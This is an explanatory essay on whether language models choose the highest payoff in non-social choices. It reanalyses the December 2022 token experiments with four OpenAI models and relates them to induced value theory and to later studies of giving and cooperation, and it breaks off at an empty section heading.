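# Do AI agents maximise their own payoffs in non-social choices, and does this hold across model generations?

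## What counts as maximising a payoff when no one else is affected

A non-social choice is one whose outcome affects only the chooser. Examples include choosing between ten dollars and five, betting on a coin toss, and dividing savings between two shares. Economists and psychologists use such choices in the laboratory to test whether people pick the option that leaves them best off. Since 2022, researchers have also given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

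One question is how often the models take the option that pays most, and whether that rate rises from one release to the next. Another is whether a model that nearly always takes this option is self-interested, meaning that it chooses the option for its own benefit. It might equally pick the larger number because it understands the exercise, and the larger number is usually the right answer in such exercises. On a simple task, both explanations predict the same choice.

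### Models, prompts and agents

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and providers charge by the token. In experiments, the prompt often combines a system message that sets a role ("you are a decision maker") with a user message that describes the task.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, researchers ask the same question many times and report a rate. The maximisation rate is the share of trials in which a model picks the option with the highest payoff, or the highest average payoff where chance is involved. Random picking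 would give a rate of 50% with two options and 33% with three. Unlike answers from a hundred people, a hundred answers from one model show how consistent that model is on that prompt, and they are weak evidence of what it would do if the wording changed.

In AI, "agent" usually means a model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes substantial progress on agents that complete longer tasks with less human oversight. Economists use the word for anything that makes choices. Most experiments on non-social choice involve agents only in the economists' sense, because the model reads a description and names an option. These experiments don't show whether the same model would choose the same way halfway through a long task with real money in an account.

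Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that 20 models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational, by how they chose between gambles. Developers train a reasoning model, typically by rewarding correct results, to work through a problem at length before it answers. This working uses extra tokens, which the user pays for but may never see, as Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues explain in *Artificial Effort* (2026). A conversational model is tuned for dialogue and answers without that extended working. The distinction is useful but somewhat blurry, since a prompt can ask a conversational model to show its steps and some reasoning models adjust how much they work.

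### Payoffs, gambles and three standards

The payoff is the stated amount of tokens, money or points that the chooser receives. A choice between 5 and 10 tokens is non-social if nobody else gains or loses by it. If taking 10 would leave another player with nothing, the choice is social, and the chooser might refuse the 10 out of concern for that player.

The usual measure of an uncertain payoff is its expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A 70% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.7 × $100 = $70. A chooser is risk-averse if it will give up some expected value for more certainty, such as by taking a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, which has an expected value of $50. An option is dominated if another available option is better in at least one respect and worse in none. A bet that pays $8 on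 heads and $3 on tails is dominated by one that pays $10 on heads and $3 on tails. Risk aversion can be a good reason to take the sure $40, but it can't justify choosing the dominated bet, and neither can any other attitude to risk, at least for someone who wants more money.

When someone claims that a model "maximises", they could have any of three standards in mind:

- Taking the largest certain sum. Offered 1, 5 or 10 tokens with no strings attached, the chooser takes 10.
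- Taking the highest expected value. This requires arithmetic, and it also requires indifference to risk.
- Choosing consistently. The choices have to fit together, as if a single ranking of the options lay behind them, but the ranking can be an odd one.

Suppose an agent wants exactly five tokens. It takes 5 when offered 1, 5 or 10, and again when offered 5 or 10. It also takes a certain 5 over an even chance of 20 or nothing, which has an expected value of 10. These choices are consistent, because a single ranking with 5 at the top explains them all. But the agent has turned down the largest certain sum in the first two choices and the highest expected value in the third. An agent that always takes the highest expected value will also take the largest certain sum and choose consistently, setting aside ties.

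Economists often test consistency with a budget task. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version. The chooser divides 100 points between asset A and asset B, and each asset has a 50% chance of being the one that pays. The returns vary over 25 rounds. If A returns $0.80 per point and B returns $0.20, putting everything into A has an expected value of $40. A very cautious chooser could put 20 points into A and 80 into B, which pays $16 whichever asset comes up. This choice gives up $24 of expected value, but someone who evens out the two outcomes in every round is still completely consistent.

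The standard score for this task is the critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that some fixed set of preferences, in which more money is always better, could account for every choice. For example, a chooser that always puts all 100 points into the poorer asset gets $20 in the round above if B pays and nothing if A does. In a later round with the returns swapped, it gets $20 if A pays and nothing if B does. In each round, it could have bought the outcome it chose in the other round for 25 points and had 75 left over, so the two choices are inconsistent for anyone who wants more money. The index measures how far every budget would have to shrink before such contradictions disappear. Here the budgets would have to shrink to a quarter, so the score is 0.25. A high score therefore rules out a consistent preference for losing money, but it doesn't show whether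 the chooser was collecting $40 a round or $16.

### Why experimenters pay people

All of this assumes that the chooser cares about the payoff. Experimenters can't directly observe whether human subjects do, so they pay them real money. The economist Vernon Smith set out the theory behind this practice, induced value theory, in *Experimental economics* (1976).

The central assumption is nonsatiation. Smith's *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980) states that if two alternatives are identical except that one yields more of the reward, and choosing costs nothing, an "autonomous individual" will always choose the one with more. When the reward is money, this means the person's utility U(M) rises with the amount of money M. If so, the action that brings the most money also brings the most utility, and the experimenter doesn't need to know anything else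 about U.

An experimenter can give a meaningless commodity a known value to a buyer by promising to pay the buyer for each unit bought. Suppose a buyer in a laboratory market will receive $5 from the experimenter for the first unit and $3 for the second. At a market price of $4, a buyer who likes money will buy one unit and stop, because the first brings a profit of $1 and the second would bring a loss of $1.

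Nonsatiation implies that a chooser takes the largest certain sum and avoids dominated options, but not that they take the option with the highest expected value, because choices involving gambles also depend on how U curves. If U is the square root of M, a sure $40 has a utility of about 6.3, while an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5. Someone with these preferences takes the $40, although the gamble's expected value is $50, and is no less self-interested for it. So when a model takes a sure sum over a gamble with a higher expected value, that choice alone is not evidence against self-interest.

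Smith was explicit that the words "costless" and "autonomous" matter. Thinking and calculating take effort, so people may skip the best option because finding it is a nuisance. They may also care what other participants earn. Healy's lecture notes, *ExpEcon Methods*, list the standard remedies for both problems: the reward should depend on what the subject does (a fee for turning up doesn't count), it should be large enough to outweigh the effort, and subjects should see only their own payoffs. A non-social choice removes the second problem by design, but it leaves open whether the subject understood the task, whether the reward was worth the effort, and whether the subject valued the reward at all.

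### Promising money to a model

That last condition is in doubt for language models. A model has no bank account, and in nearly all of these experiments the payoff is a sentence in a prompt. The token experiments of December 2022 were an attempt to get around this by offering something a model might conceivably use. The later argument over whose payoff it is starts from the same problem.

Belotti and colleagues gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small Sudokus. Some prompts offered money for each correct answer and others didn't, but the offer had no detectable effect on accuracy. Every model already scored 100% on addition, but the average on Sudoku was only 25%, which left room for any extra effort to show. The result fits the view that money isn't a reward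 for these models, but it also fits the view that they were already doing as well as they could, or that an unbacked promise in a prompt would do little to motivate anyone.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on consistency in the budget task, with four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. Taking the payment rule out of the prompt made almost no difference; the clearest change was a drop of 0.004 in the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Making the returns a thousand times larger did affect one small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, whose score fell from 0.980 to 0.802. Under induced value theory, we would expect more care at higher stakes. The model seems to have had trouble processing the larger numbers, which suggests that it was treating the payoffs as numbers in a calculation.

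In that study, the standard prompt for the investment task told the model to look for solutions that "maximize your payoff". The version without incentives dropped this and asked for the solutions the model liked most, so the comparison removed an instruction as well as the promise of payment. It also measured consistency, which can stay perfect while the expected payoff more than halves, as the cautious investor above shows. A model that maximises when the prompt tells it to shows that it can follow an instruction. A prompt that states the payoffs and leaves the goal open is a better test of what the model does by default, though the model may still infer the goal.

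Smith's 1980 paper leaves some room for unpaid experiments. People can attach "game value" to make-believe profits, and if they enjoy larger ones more, they will choose as they would for money. Smith added that results from such role-play are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the subjects and the difficulty of the task. His *Method in Experiment* (2002) points out that every experiment tests a theory together with background assumptions, including that the payoffs are adequate and the instructions clear. If a model turns down the larger sum, it may lack any tendency to maximise, it may have misread the prompt, or the payoff may have had no value for it.

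### Size, training and generation

Comparisons of "weaker" and "stronger" models, or of "older" and "newer" ones, tend to run together three things that can vary separately.

Models differ in size, which researchers measure by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in four sizes named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. OpenAI didn't publish which name went with which size, but EleutherAI, a research group, compared their test scores with those of models of known size and estimated that they had about 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. By these estimates, Davinci is about 500 times as large as Ada. All four belong to the same release, so a difference between them is evidence about size rather than generation.

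Models can also differ because of how they were trained. Two models of the same size, and even with the same starting point, can diverge if their developer tunes one for dialogue and the other for mathematical reasoning. Ge and colleagues compared several such pairs among models whose weights anyone can download, and found that training for mathematical reasoning was the main difference between models close to the expected-value benchmark and those further from it. A jump between an older conversational model and a newer reasoning model could therefore come entirely from the change in training.

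A model generation is a successive release in one developer's line, and a newer model is not necessarily larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives a guess of around 400 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, which would make it considerably smaller than OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023.

The cleanest way to study generations is to compare models from the same product tier released at different dates, such as successive versions of Claude Sonnet. Belotti and colleagues did this for their effort tasks. Average accuracy rose by 22 percentage points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 21 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet gained 11 points between versions 3.7 and 4.5, then fell slightly in version 4.6, the only exception to the upward trend. These figures measure accuracy, and a model can get better at arithmetic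 without changing what it chooses. Even within a tier, developers change the data, the training and probably the size between releases, usually without publishing the details. Such comparisons can show that newer models maximise more often, but explaining why requires pairs of models that differ in a single known respect, and few such pairs exist among the leading commercial models.

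## The token experiments of December 2022

In December 2022, Johnson and Obradovich offered four OpenAI models payment in tokens, which customers buy from OpenAI to run its models, and recorded how many tokens each model took (*Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, 2023). The most capable model, text-davinci-003, took the largest payoff in 92% of its intelligible replies, compared with 18% for text-ada-001, 19% for text-babbage-001 and 16% for text-curie-001.

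The researchers wanted this result as a baseline for a dictator game, in which the same models could share their tokens, because giving tokens away is a sacrifice only for a chooser that would otherwise keep them. The baseline task is also about as direct a test as possible of whether a model takes the largest certain sum, since it involves no gamble and hardly any arithmetic. But the results of the three smaller models depend heavily on how the researchers phrased the offer.

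### The offer

Each prompt offered up to X tokens in one of two wordings, where X was a whole number from 10 to 1,000. In the Accept wording, the experimenter would buy no tokens if the model wrote "0", and the model could accept up to X tokens by writing a number from 1 to X. In the Refuse wording, the experimenter would buy all X tokens if the model wrote "0", and the model could refuse up to X of them by writing a number from 1 to X.

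If the model writes the number r, its payoff is r tokens in the Accept wording and X − r tokens in the Refuse wording. With X = 400, the best reply is 400 to the Accept prompt and 0 to the Refuse prompt. Scoring was all-or-nothing, so a model that refused 1 token out of 400 failed the trial, just like a model that refused all 400.

The stakes were the 991 whole numbers from 10 to 1,000. Each was tested with two wordings on four models, for a total of 7,928 decisions. A script sent the prompts in random order through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets programs query the models. Each model received each prompt once, so a rate of 90% means that the model maximised at 90% of the stakes. The rate doesn't measure how often the model would maximise if it received the same prompt repeatedly.

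Johnson and Obradovich preregistered the experiment, filing their plan before they collected the data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that experiments on models are cheap to scale up. Without a registered plan, a researcher could try dozens of phrasings in an afternoon and report only the one that gave the result they wanted.

The task is non-social in the usual laboratory sense, which ignores the experimenter. But the user making the offer pays more when the model takes more tokens, so a model that gives some weight to the user's expense would have a reason to take less than X.

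### Paying in tokens

The same researchers also used this method of payment in an experiment on trust, *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2022). They promised to buy tokens for the use of davinci-003, depending on what it chose. Such an incentive consists entirely of something the experimenter does outside the model, and does not change the model's training or internal workings.

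At the time, 1,000 davinci-003 tokens cost $0.02, so the largest offer in the Accept and Refuse task was worth two cents and the smallest a fiftieth of a cent. If davinci-003 had maximised its payoff in every trial, it would have earned about a million tokens, or $20.

The stakes in the trust study were much larger, ranging from $5.30 to $16.20 in steps of ten cents, or 265,000 to 810,000 tokens per decision. The researchers took this range from the middle half of the stakes in earlier trust games with people, adjusted for inflation. In the trust game itself, Johnson paid with his own money instead of research funds, so that both sides had something at stake. OpenAI limited how fast a customer could buy tokens, and he was still making the payments when the preprint came out.

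The purchases were real, but the model wrote its reply before the experimenter paid, and no later prompt told it about the payment. In the trust study, the model could distinguish a real offer from a hypothetical one only by the wording, which was "I will buy" for the real offer and "Imagine that I hypothetically will buy" for the hypothetical one, whereas a human subject can see the banknotes on the desk. Token payments make the offer honest, but they don't establish that the model treats it as more than text, let alone that tokens benefit a model.

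### Why the task needed two wordings

If the researchers had used only the Accept wording, a model could have scored 100% without understanding what it was accepting, by repeating the largest number in the prompt, which was always X. If they had used only the Refuse wording, it could have scored 100% by always writing 0.

Johnson and Obradovich used both wordings to rule out this kind of copying. An agent that always repeated X would refuse everything under the Refuse wording, and one that always wrote 0 would take nothing under the Accept wording, so each habit would maximise the agent's payoff under only one of the wordings.

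Pooling the two wordings into one rate removes much of this safeguard. A model with either habit gets a pooled rate of 50%, which looks like a weak tendency to maximise when the model is really ignoring half of the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) found a very similar pattern when it gave GPT-3 models ordinary instructions and negated versions of them. The larger models did worse on the negated instructions, and the average of the two stayed at about 50% regardless of size, as it would for a model that treated opposite instructions as the same.

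A model that picked a whole number from 0 to X at random would choose the best reply with probability 1/(X + 1), which averages about 0.5% over the range of stakes. The smaller models chose it far more often, at pooled rates of 16% to 19%, so something in the prompts led them to the best reply on some trials.

The counts that Johnson and Obradovich published make it possible to work out the rates for each wording:

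| Model | Pooled | Accept | Refuse | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada-001 | 18% | 0.4% (2 of 527) | 63.7% (130 of 204) | 0.4% |
| babbage-001 | 19% | 36.6% (358 of 978) | 0.5% (5 of 981) | 0.5% |
| curie-001 | 16% | 2.2% (21 of 941) | 31.4% (259 of 826) | 2.2% |
| davinci-003 | 92% | 86.6% (856 of 989) | 98.1% (972 of 991) | 86.6% |

The three smaller models have nearly the same pooled rate but quite different results on the two wordings. Babbage-001 took the full sum in over a third of the Accept trials and almost never in the Refuse trials, which is what we'd expect if it often repeated X. Ada-001 and curie-001 show the reverse pattern, which fits a tendency to write 0. Each model did so badly on one wording that its successes on the other are not evidence of maximising.

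Davinci-003 differs from the other three models in how little of its record the two habits could explain. Suppose that it repeated X on a share c of trials, wrote 0 on a share z, and gave the reply that suited the wording on a share u. A habit that ignores the wording should be equally common under both wordings, so the Accept rate is u + c and the Refuse rate is u + z. The three shares can't add up to more than 100%, so u is at least 86.6% + 98.1% − 100%, or about 85%. It also can't exceed the lower of the two rates, 86.6%. The same reasoning caps u at 0.4% for ada-001, 0.5% for babbage-001 and 2.2% for curie-001.

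This rules out blind copying as the main explanation for davinci-003, but a model could still pass both wordings through another shortcut, by linking "accept" with a large number and "refuse" with none. A third wording, in which the best reply was neither the largest nor the smallest number in the prompt, would have been a harder test.

### Evidence of copying from other tasks

Other researchers noticed babbage and curie repeating numbers at around the same time. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave OpenAI's models 150 puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. An example of one type asks how long 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets. The answer is 7 hours, and 7 is also the most frequent number in the question. Babbage and curie each solved 15% of the puzzles, and all but one of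 their correct answers were to puzzles of this type. The models tended to repeat the most frequent number in other tasks too, so these correct answers look accidental.

Babbage-001's results in the token task closely fit this habit of repeating the most frequent number. In the Refuse wording, X appears three times and 0 once, so a model with this habit will always refuse. Babbage-001 failed 99.5% of those trials. In the Accept wording, X and 0 appear twice each, and babbage-001 passed about a third of the trials. Curie-001's results fit less well, because it passed 31% of the Refuse trials, which the same habit should have made it fail.

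Other habits may also have caused failures. In the sharing game, which had similarly built prompts, all three smaller models replied 1 most often, and a model that always wrote 1 would fail both wordings here. The published table counts passes and failures but doesn't list the numbers the models wrote, so we can't tell from it which habit caused which failure.

Newer models don't copy so crudely, but numbers in a prompt still influence their answers. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for anchoring, the tendency of an answer to move towards a number mentioned just before it. More reasoning before the answer did not reduce anchoring. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt seemed to help slightly, but there were only five anchoring questions and the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Experimenters who give a current model a task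 like this one would still do well to vary the position of the best number.

### Replies that made no sense

The rates given so far exclude replies that Johnson and Obradovich couldn't interpret. Some listed a series of numbers, some rephrased the prompt and others were garbled. The researchers read through the replies, wrote a program to flag the unusable ones, and checked its output by hand.

Dropping such replies flatters the weaker models. A person who answered a simple offer of money with a string of gibberish would not have maximised anything. Counting every unintelligible reply as a failure gives these rates:

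| Model | Unintelligible | Accept | Refuse | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada-001 | 63% | 0.2% | 13.1% | 6.7% |
| babbage-001 | 1% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 18.3% |
| curie-001 | 11% | 2.1% | 26.1% | 14.1% |
| davinci-003 | 0.1% | 86.4% | 98.1% | 92.2% |

Including unintelligible replies in the total changes Ada-001's result most. Its 63.7% in the Refuse wording was the best result of any smaller model on either wording, but it was based on only 204 intelligible replies out of 991. Davinci-003's result hardly changes, because only 2 of its 1,982 replies were unintelligible.

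A readable reply does not necessarily mean that a model understood the task. Babbage-001 almost always produced a number, but in about 11% of its decisions the number was larger than the X on offer. Ada-001 did this in less than 2% of cases, curie-001 in less than 1%, and davinci-003 never.

The differences between the four models look like differences in comprehension, and results from a task with no payoff support this reading. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, asked the same four models, among others, to score translations. When the prompt asked for a score from 0 to 100, ada-001 gave no meaningful replies. Babbage-001's scores put two translation systems in the same order as human experts did 39% of the time and curie-001's 54%, which is close to guessing, while davinci-003's reached 88%. The models were offered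 no reward, so differences in how much they wanted one can't explain these results. The models rank in much the same order on the token task, so there is little reason to explain those results that way either.

The token task also required little reasoning from davinci-003. Hagendorff and colleagues found that the model solved only 5% of the questions in the puzzle experiment, compared with 38% for people. A model that is very easy to mislead can apparently still choose the larger of two plainly stated sums.

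### Stakes, and a prediction of 95%

Before the experiment, Johnson and Obradovich predicted a maximisation rate of 95%. Davinci-003's rate was slightly lower, and 133 of its 152 intelligible failures occurred with the Accept wording.

It isn't clear why. The prompt puts "0" in quotation marks right after the word "write", which may make 0 a natural reply, and in the Accept wording that reply earns nothing. A model tuned to please people might also be reluctant to take the experimenter's money, but then davinci-003 should also have refused tokens in the Refuse wording, where it failed to take the full sum in only 19 of 991 trials.

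Davinci-003 and ada-001 maximised more often as the number of tokens offered (X) rose, while babbage-001 and curie-001 showed no significant change. For davinci-003, the rounded coefficients in the published regression imply an Accept rate of about 75% at 10 tokens and about 94% at 1,000. This increase could be a response to the incentive, as induced value theory predicts.

The result for ada-001 makes explanations of that kind hard to accept. Its regression implies a much steeper rise in the Refuse wording, from roughly a third of intelligible replies at 10 tokens to roughly 90% at 1,000. If a rise with the stakes were a sign of motivation, ada-001 would be the most motivated of the four models, yet most of its answers were unusable. More plausibly, changing the number in the prompt shifts the probabilities of what comes next for reasons unrelated to its value. Davinci-003's smaller rise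 could have the same cause. In the trust study, where the stakes were hundreds of times larger, their size had no significant effect on davinci-003's choices in any condition.

### A certain sum or an unknown draw

Accepting tokens tests whether a model takes the largest certain sum. The trust study also included a non-social choice that comes closer to testing whether a model maximises expected value. Johnson and Obradovich told davinci-003 that if it wrote "B", they would buy X tokens, and if it wrote "A", they would buy a number of tokens between 0 and 3X, determined by a randomising device. They ran the experiment in two waves, typing the prompts by hand in the first and automating them in the second. In each wave, they presented 110 different stakes, each once as a real offer and once as a hypothetical one.

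| Wave and type of offer | Uncertain draw | Certain X | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, real | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| First wave, hypothetical | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Second wave, real | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| Second wave, hypothetical | 3 | 105 | 2 |

The model davinci-003 took the certain sum all 220 times when the offers were real, but took the draw 13 times when they were hypothetical. This difference was statistically significant in the first wave but not in the second, so there is only weak evidence that the promise of real tokens made the model more cautious.

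If every number from 0 to 3X is equally likely, these choices fall well short of maximising expected value. The draw is then worth 1.5X on average, 50% more than the certain sum X, and it beats X two times out of three. At the top stake of $16.20, the draw would be worth $24.30 on average. Over the 110 real offers in one wave, davinci-003 earned about $1,180 worth of tokens, while the draws would have earned it about $1,770 on average.

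Moderate risk aversion wouldn't explain this either. If a chooser's utility is again the square root of the payoff, a draw spread evenly between 0 and 3X has an average utility of (2/3)√(3X), or about 1.15√X. The certain sum of X has a utility of only √X, so this chooser would take the draw. It would accept a certain sum instead only if that sum were at least 1.33X.

But the prompt doesn't say that every number is equally likely. Johnson and Obradovich deliberately left the device unspecified because they wanted a choice under uncertainty, where the odds are unknown, to match the trust game. A device that pays 3X with probability p and nothing otherwise also fits the description. Its expected value is 3pX, which exceeds X only if p is greater than one third, and the prompt gives no information about p. Someone who judges an option by the worst odds the description allows would value the draw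 at nothing and take X every time. That is extremely cautious, but it isn't a mistake, and a self-interested person could well choose this way. The certain sum isn't a dominated option, since the draw can pay less.

The certain sum was always labelled "B" and always came first in the prompt, so a model that favoured either the letter "B" or the first option would produce the same results. Davinci-003 had no fixed habit of writing "B", though. In the trust game, it wrote "A" in 180 of 220 real offers, where "A" meant letting the experimenter decide how many tokens to buy, again between 0 and 3X.

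That contrast fits poorly with the view that davinci-003 was simply being careful with its payoff. The model accepted uncertainty when it came from the experimenter but rejected it when it came from a randomising device, even though only the experimenter had a reason to buy as few tokens as possible. An agent concerned only with its own tokens would, if anything, be more wary of the experimenter.

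### A comparison of capability, not of generations

Johnson and Obradovich suggested repeating their experiments over time and with more models, to trace how such behaviour emerges. Their own four models do not begin that series, because OpenAI sold them all at the same time, as alternatives with different prices and speeds. OpenAI later withdrew them together. Its *GPT-4 API general availability* lists all four among the models that would become unavailable on 4 January 2024.

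The models differ in size. By EleutherAI's estimates, the original davinci is about 26 times as large as curie, the next largest, but OpenAI hadn't disclosed the size of davinci-003, a later model.

The four models also differ in training. OpenAI had tuned the three smaller models on examples of good answers written by people. For davinci-003 it used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained further to give answers with high predicted ratings. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes this process and dates the release to 28 November, days before the token experiment. Davinci-003 was the newest and largest of the four models, and the only one trained this way. One or more of these differences could explain its lead in the token task.

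Refusing reverses the meaning of the number the model writes, so tests of negation are relevant here, and they give some idea of how size and training contribute. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) asked models whether pairs such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love" were the same or different. Guessing would score 50%. Babbage-001 scored 49%, curie-001 50% and davinci-003 99%. The earlier text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had tuned in the same way as the small models, scored only 51%.

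Training therefore seems to account for much of the gap, but size matters too. When Zhang and colleagues added a sentence explaining that negated sentences differ from the originals, davinci-001 rose to 94%, while babbage-001 and curie-001 stayed at chance. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) gives training a larger role. On most of its negation benchmarks, davinci-001 did no better than much smaller models, and davinci-003 did best on most of the classification tasks. However, negation can't fully explain the token task results, because ada-001 and curie-001 did better on the Refuse wording than on the Accept wording.

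Some of davinci-003's advantage may have come from being more ready to follow a prompt's instructions and reply in the expected form, which the token task rewards, rather than from being more capable. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike said it scored higher with human raters "without being fundamentally more capable" than the model it was built on.

Running the same 1,982 prompts on text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI was also selling in December 2022, would have been a fairer test of successive versions. It would have compared three releases from the top of one product line. A high rate for davinci-001 would have suggested that davinci-003 had a higher rate than the smaller models because of its size, while a low rate would have suggested that changes in training between versions were the reason.

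## The dictator game for which the token task was a control

In a dictator game, one player alone decides how much of a sum to give to another. A player that cared only about its own payoff would give nothing, so economists usually treat the amount given as a measure of altruism, which here means giving up some of one's own payoff to benefit someone else. Johnson and Obradovich ran this game in 2022 with the same four OpenAI models they used in the token task. The recipient was another AI model, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. Davinci-003 shared a median of about 30% of its tokens, while the three smaller models shared a median of 1% or less.

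The token task gives some support to the conclusion that davinci-003 was generous, but none to the conclusion that the smaller models were selfish.

### Why giving needs a baseline

With the token task as a baseline, the inference from sharing to altruism has four steps:

1. When the choice affects nobody else, the model takes every token it can get.
2. The dictator game adds a recipient and otherwise offers much the same choice.
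3. If the model now keeps less, the recipient is probably the reason.
4. The model has therefore given up tokens that it would otherwise have taken, and someone else has benefited.

This is altruism in a purely behavioural sense, regardless of motive. If the first step fails, we can't infer generosity or selfishness from the amount shared. A model that leaves 30% of the tokens unclaimed when it is alone gives up nothing by sharing 30%. Keeping 99% of the tokens in a dictator game doesn't show that a model is selfish if it often passes up free tokens, because we have no evidence that it was trying to keep them.

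The three smaller models failed the token task, taking the full sum in fewer than one in five intelligible trials. In the dictator game, they often shared exactly one token. A habit of writing "1" looks extremely selfish in this game, because the model keeps 399 of the 400 tokens, but it would have looked extremely generous if the prompt had asked how many tokens to keep.

Davinci-003 took the full sum in 92% of the non-social trials. In the dictator game, the median share it gave away was 30%, so it gave at least that much in half of its decisions. The 8% of non-social trials in which it did not take the full sum are too few to explain this. It also shared 32% to 36% with other models, 24% with the charity and 22% with the experimenter, so it was not just giving the same fraction every time.

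### What passing the control shows

Davinci-003 could evidently work out which reply brought the most tokens. It doesn't follow that it wanted them.

Two different kinds of agent would produce roughly the results that Johnson and Obradovich found in both tasks. One wants tokens but is willing to give some up for others. The other wants nothing and writes what a person would probably write. This second agent would take all the tokens when no one else is affected, because most people would, and would share about as much as people do in the dictator game. Human dictators give about 28% on average, according to *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and davinci-003 gave 30%.

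The control is therefore much more informative when a model fails it, because we then can't interpret the model's sharing at all. Passing rules out confusion, but the sharing could still be imitation, so passing is necessary but not sufficient for calling a model self-interested or altruistic.

Describing the tokens as real rather than hypothetical affected davinci-003's answers, but not in the way that a desire for tokens would predict. In Johnson and Obradovich's trust game, the model trusted the experimenter more often when the offer was real. In the non-social choice from the same study, real offers moved it, if anything, towards the certain sum. An agent that became more protective of its payoff when the tokens were real should have become more careful in both tasks.

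Another approach is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its giving changes while its understanding stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They compared its activity when the prompt called it generous and when the prompt called it selfish, and used the difference to build a steering vector, a pattern they could add to or subtract from the model's activity as it answered. Without steering, the model gave away 46.4% on average. Adding the vector moved its gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero.

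The vector barely changed the model's answers to three short reasoning puzzles, which also require a number as the answer but involve no other person. So it doesn't simply distort every number the model produces. This is good evidence that how much a model gives can vary separately from its ability to answer questions.

It is weaker evidence that the vector represents generosity. In every game tested, steering towards generosity also produced larger numbers in the reply. It raised gifts, contributions to a group project and the smallest offer the model would accept from someone else. In a trust game, the average investment rose from 16.4% of the endowment to 43.2%. A vector that favoured larger numbers whenever the model had to divide a sum would have the same effects, and puzzles with a single correct answer are a poor test for that. The Accept wording would be a better test, because a larger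 number there means more for the model. Steering towards selfishness should leave the amount the model accepts at the maximum, while steering towards small numbers would reduce it.

### Reasoning models give less

Researchers have since tested many newer models on sharing and cooperation. Four of the studies discussed below report large differences between models, but none of them pairs its games with an equivalent choice that affects only the chooser.

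In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared reasoning models with conversational models from the same four developers. In their dictator game, the model divided 100 points with a partner who had none. In their public goods game, each of four players either kept 100 points or contributed them to a project that doubled the total and split it evenly. Each model played each game 100 times.

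| Conversational model → reasoning model | Average share given as dictator | Contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 99% → 93% |

The reasoning models gave less in every pair. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it uses the same model with extended thinking off and on. Claude's contributions in the public goods game hardly changed. The large drops in that game come from pairs in which the developer also changed the training.

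The missing control matters most in the public goods game. A contribution of 100 points is doubled and split equally among the four players, so the contributor loses 50 points and each of the others gains 50. GPT-4o may have contributed out of something like generosity, or because it didn't work out that it would lose points. o1 may be less generous or just better at the arithmetic. A non-social version would offer to exchange 100 points for 50 with nobody else involved. If GPT-4o often accepted that exchange, its contributions in the game would look like mistakes.

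The dictator game leaves less room for error, since the prompt states that the model earns whatever it doesn't give away. GPT-4o split the points evenly in 99% of trials, and I doubt that arithmetic errors explain this. But the prompt described future interaction as uncertain, so a self-interested player might share in the hope of getting something back.

Reasoning models give less, which could reflect either a general shift towards calculating the highest payoff or a change in how they treat other people. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models also come closer to maximising expected value in gambles, where there is nobody to be generous to, which fits the first explanation. Running both the dictator game and a non-social baseline on the same eight models would have helped to separate the two.

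Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to write out its reasoning in the public goods game. Its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% when it wrote 15 steps. Different training can't explain this drop, because the model was the same. In one trial with five steps, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the game's instructions never told the model to pursue its own interest. That step could reflect a preference the model already had, but it also looks a lot like a textbook method for solving games.

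### Cooperation across generations

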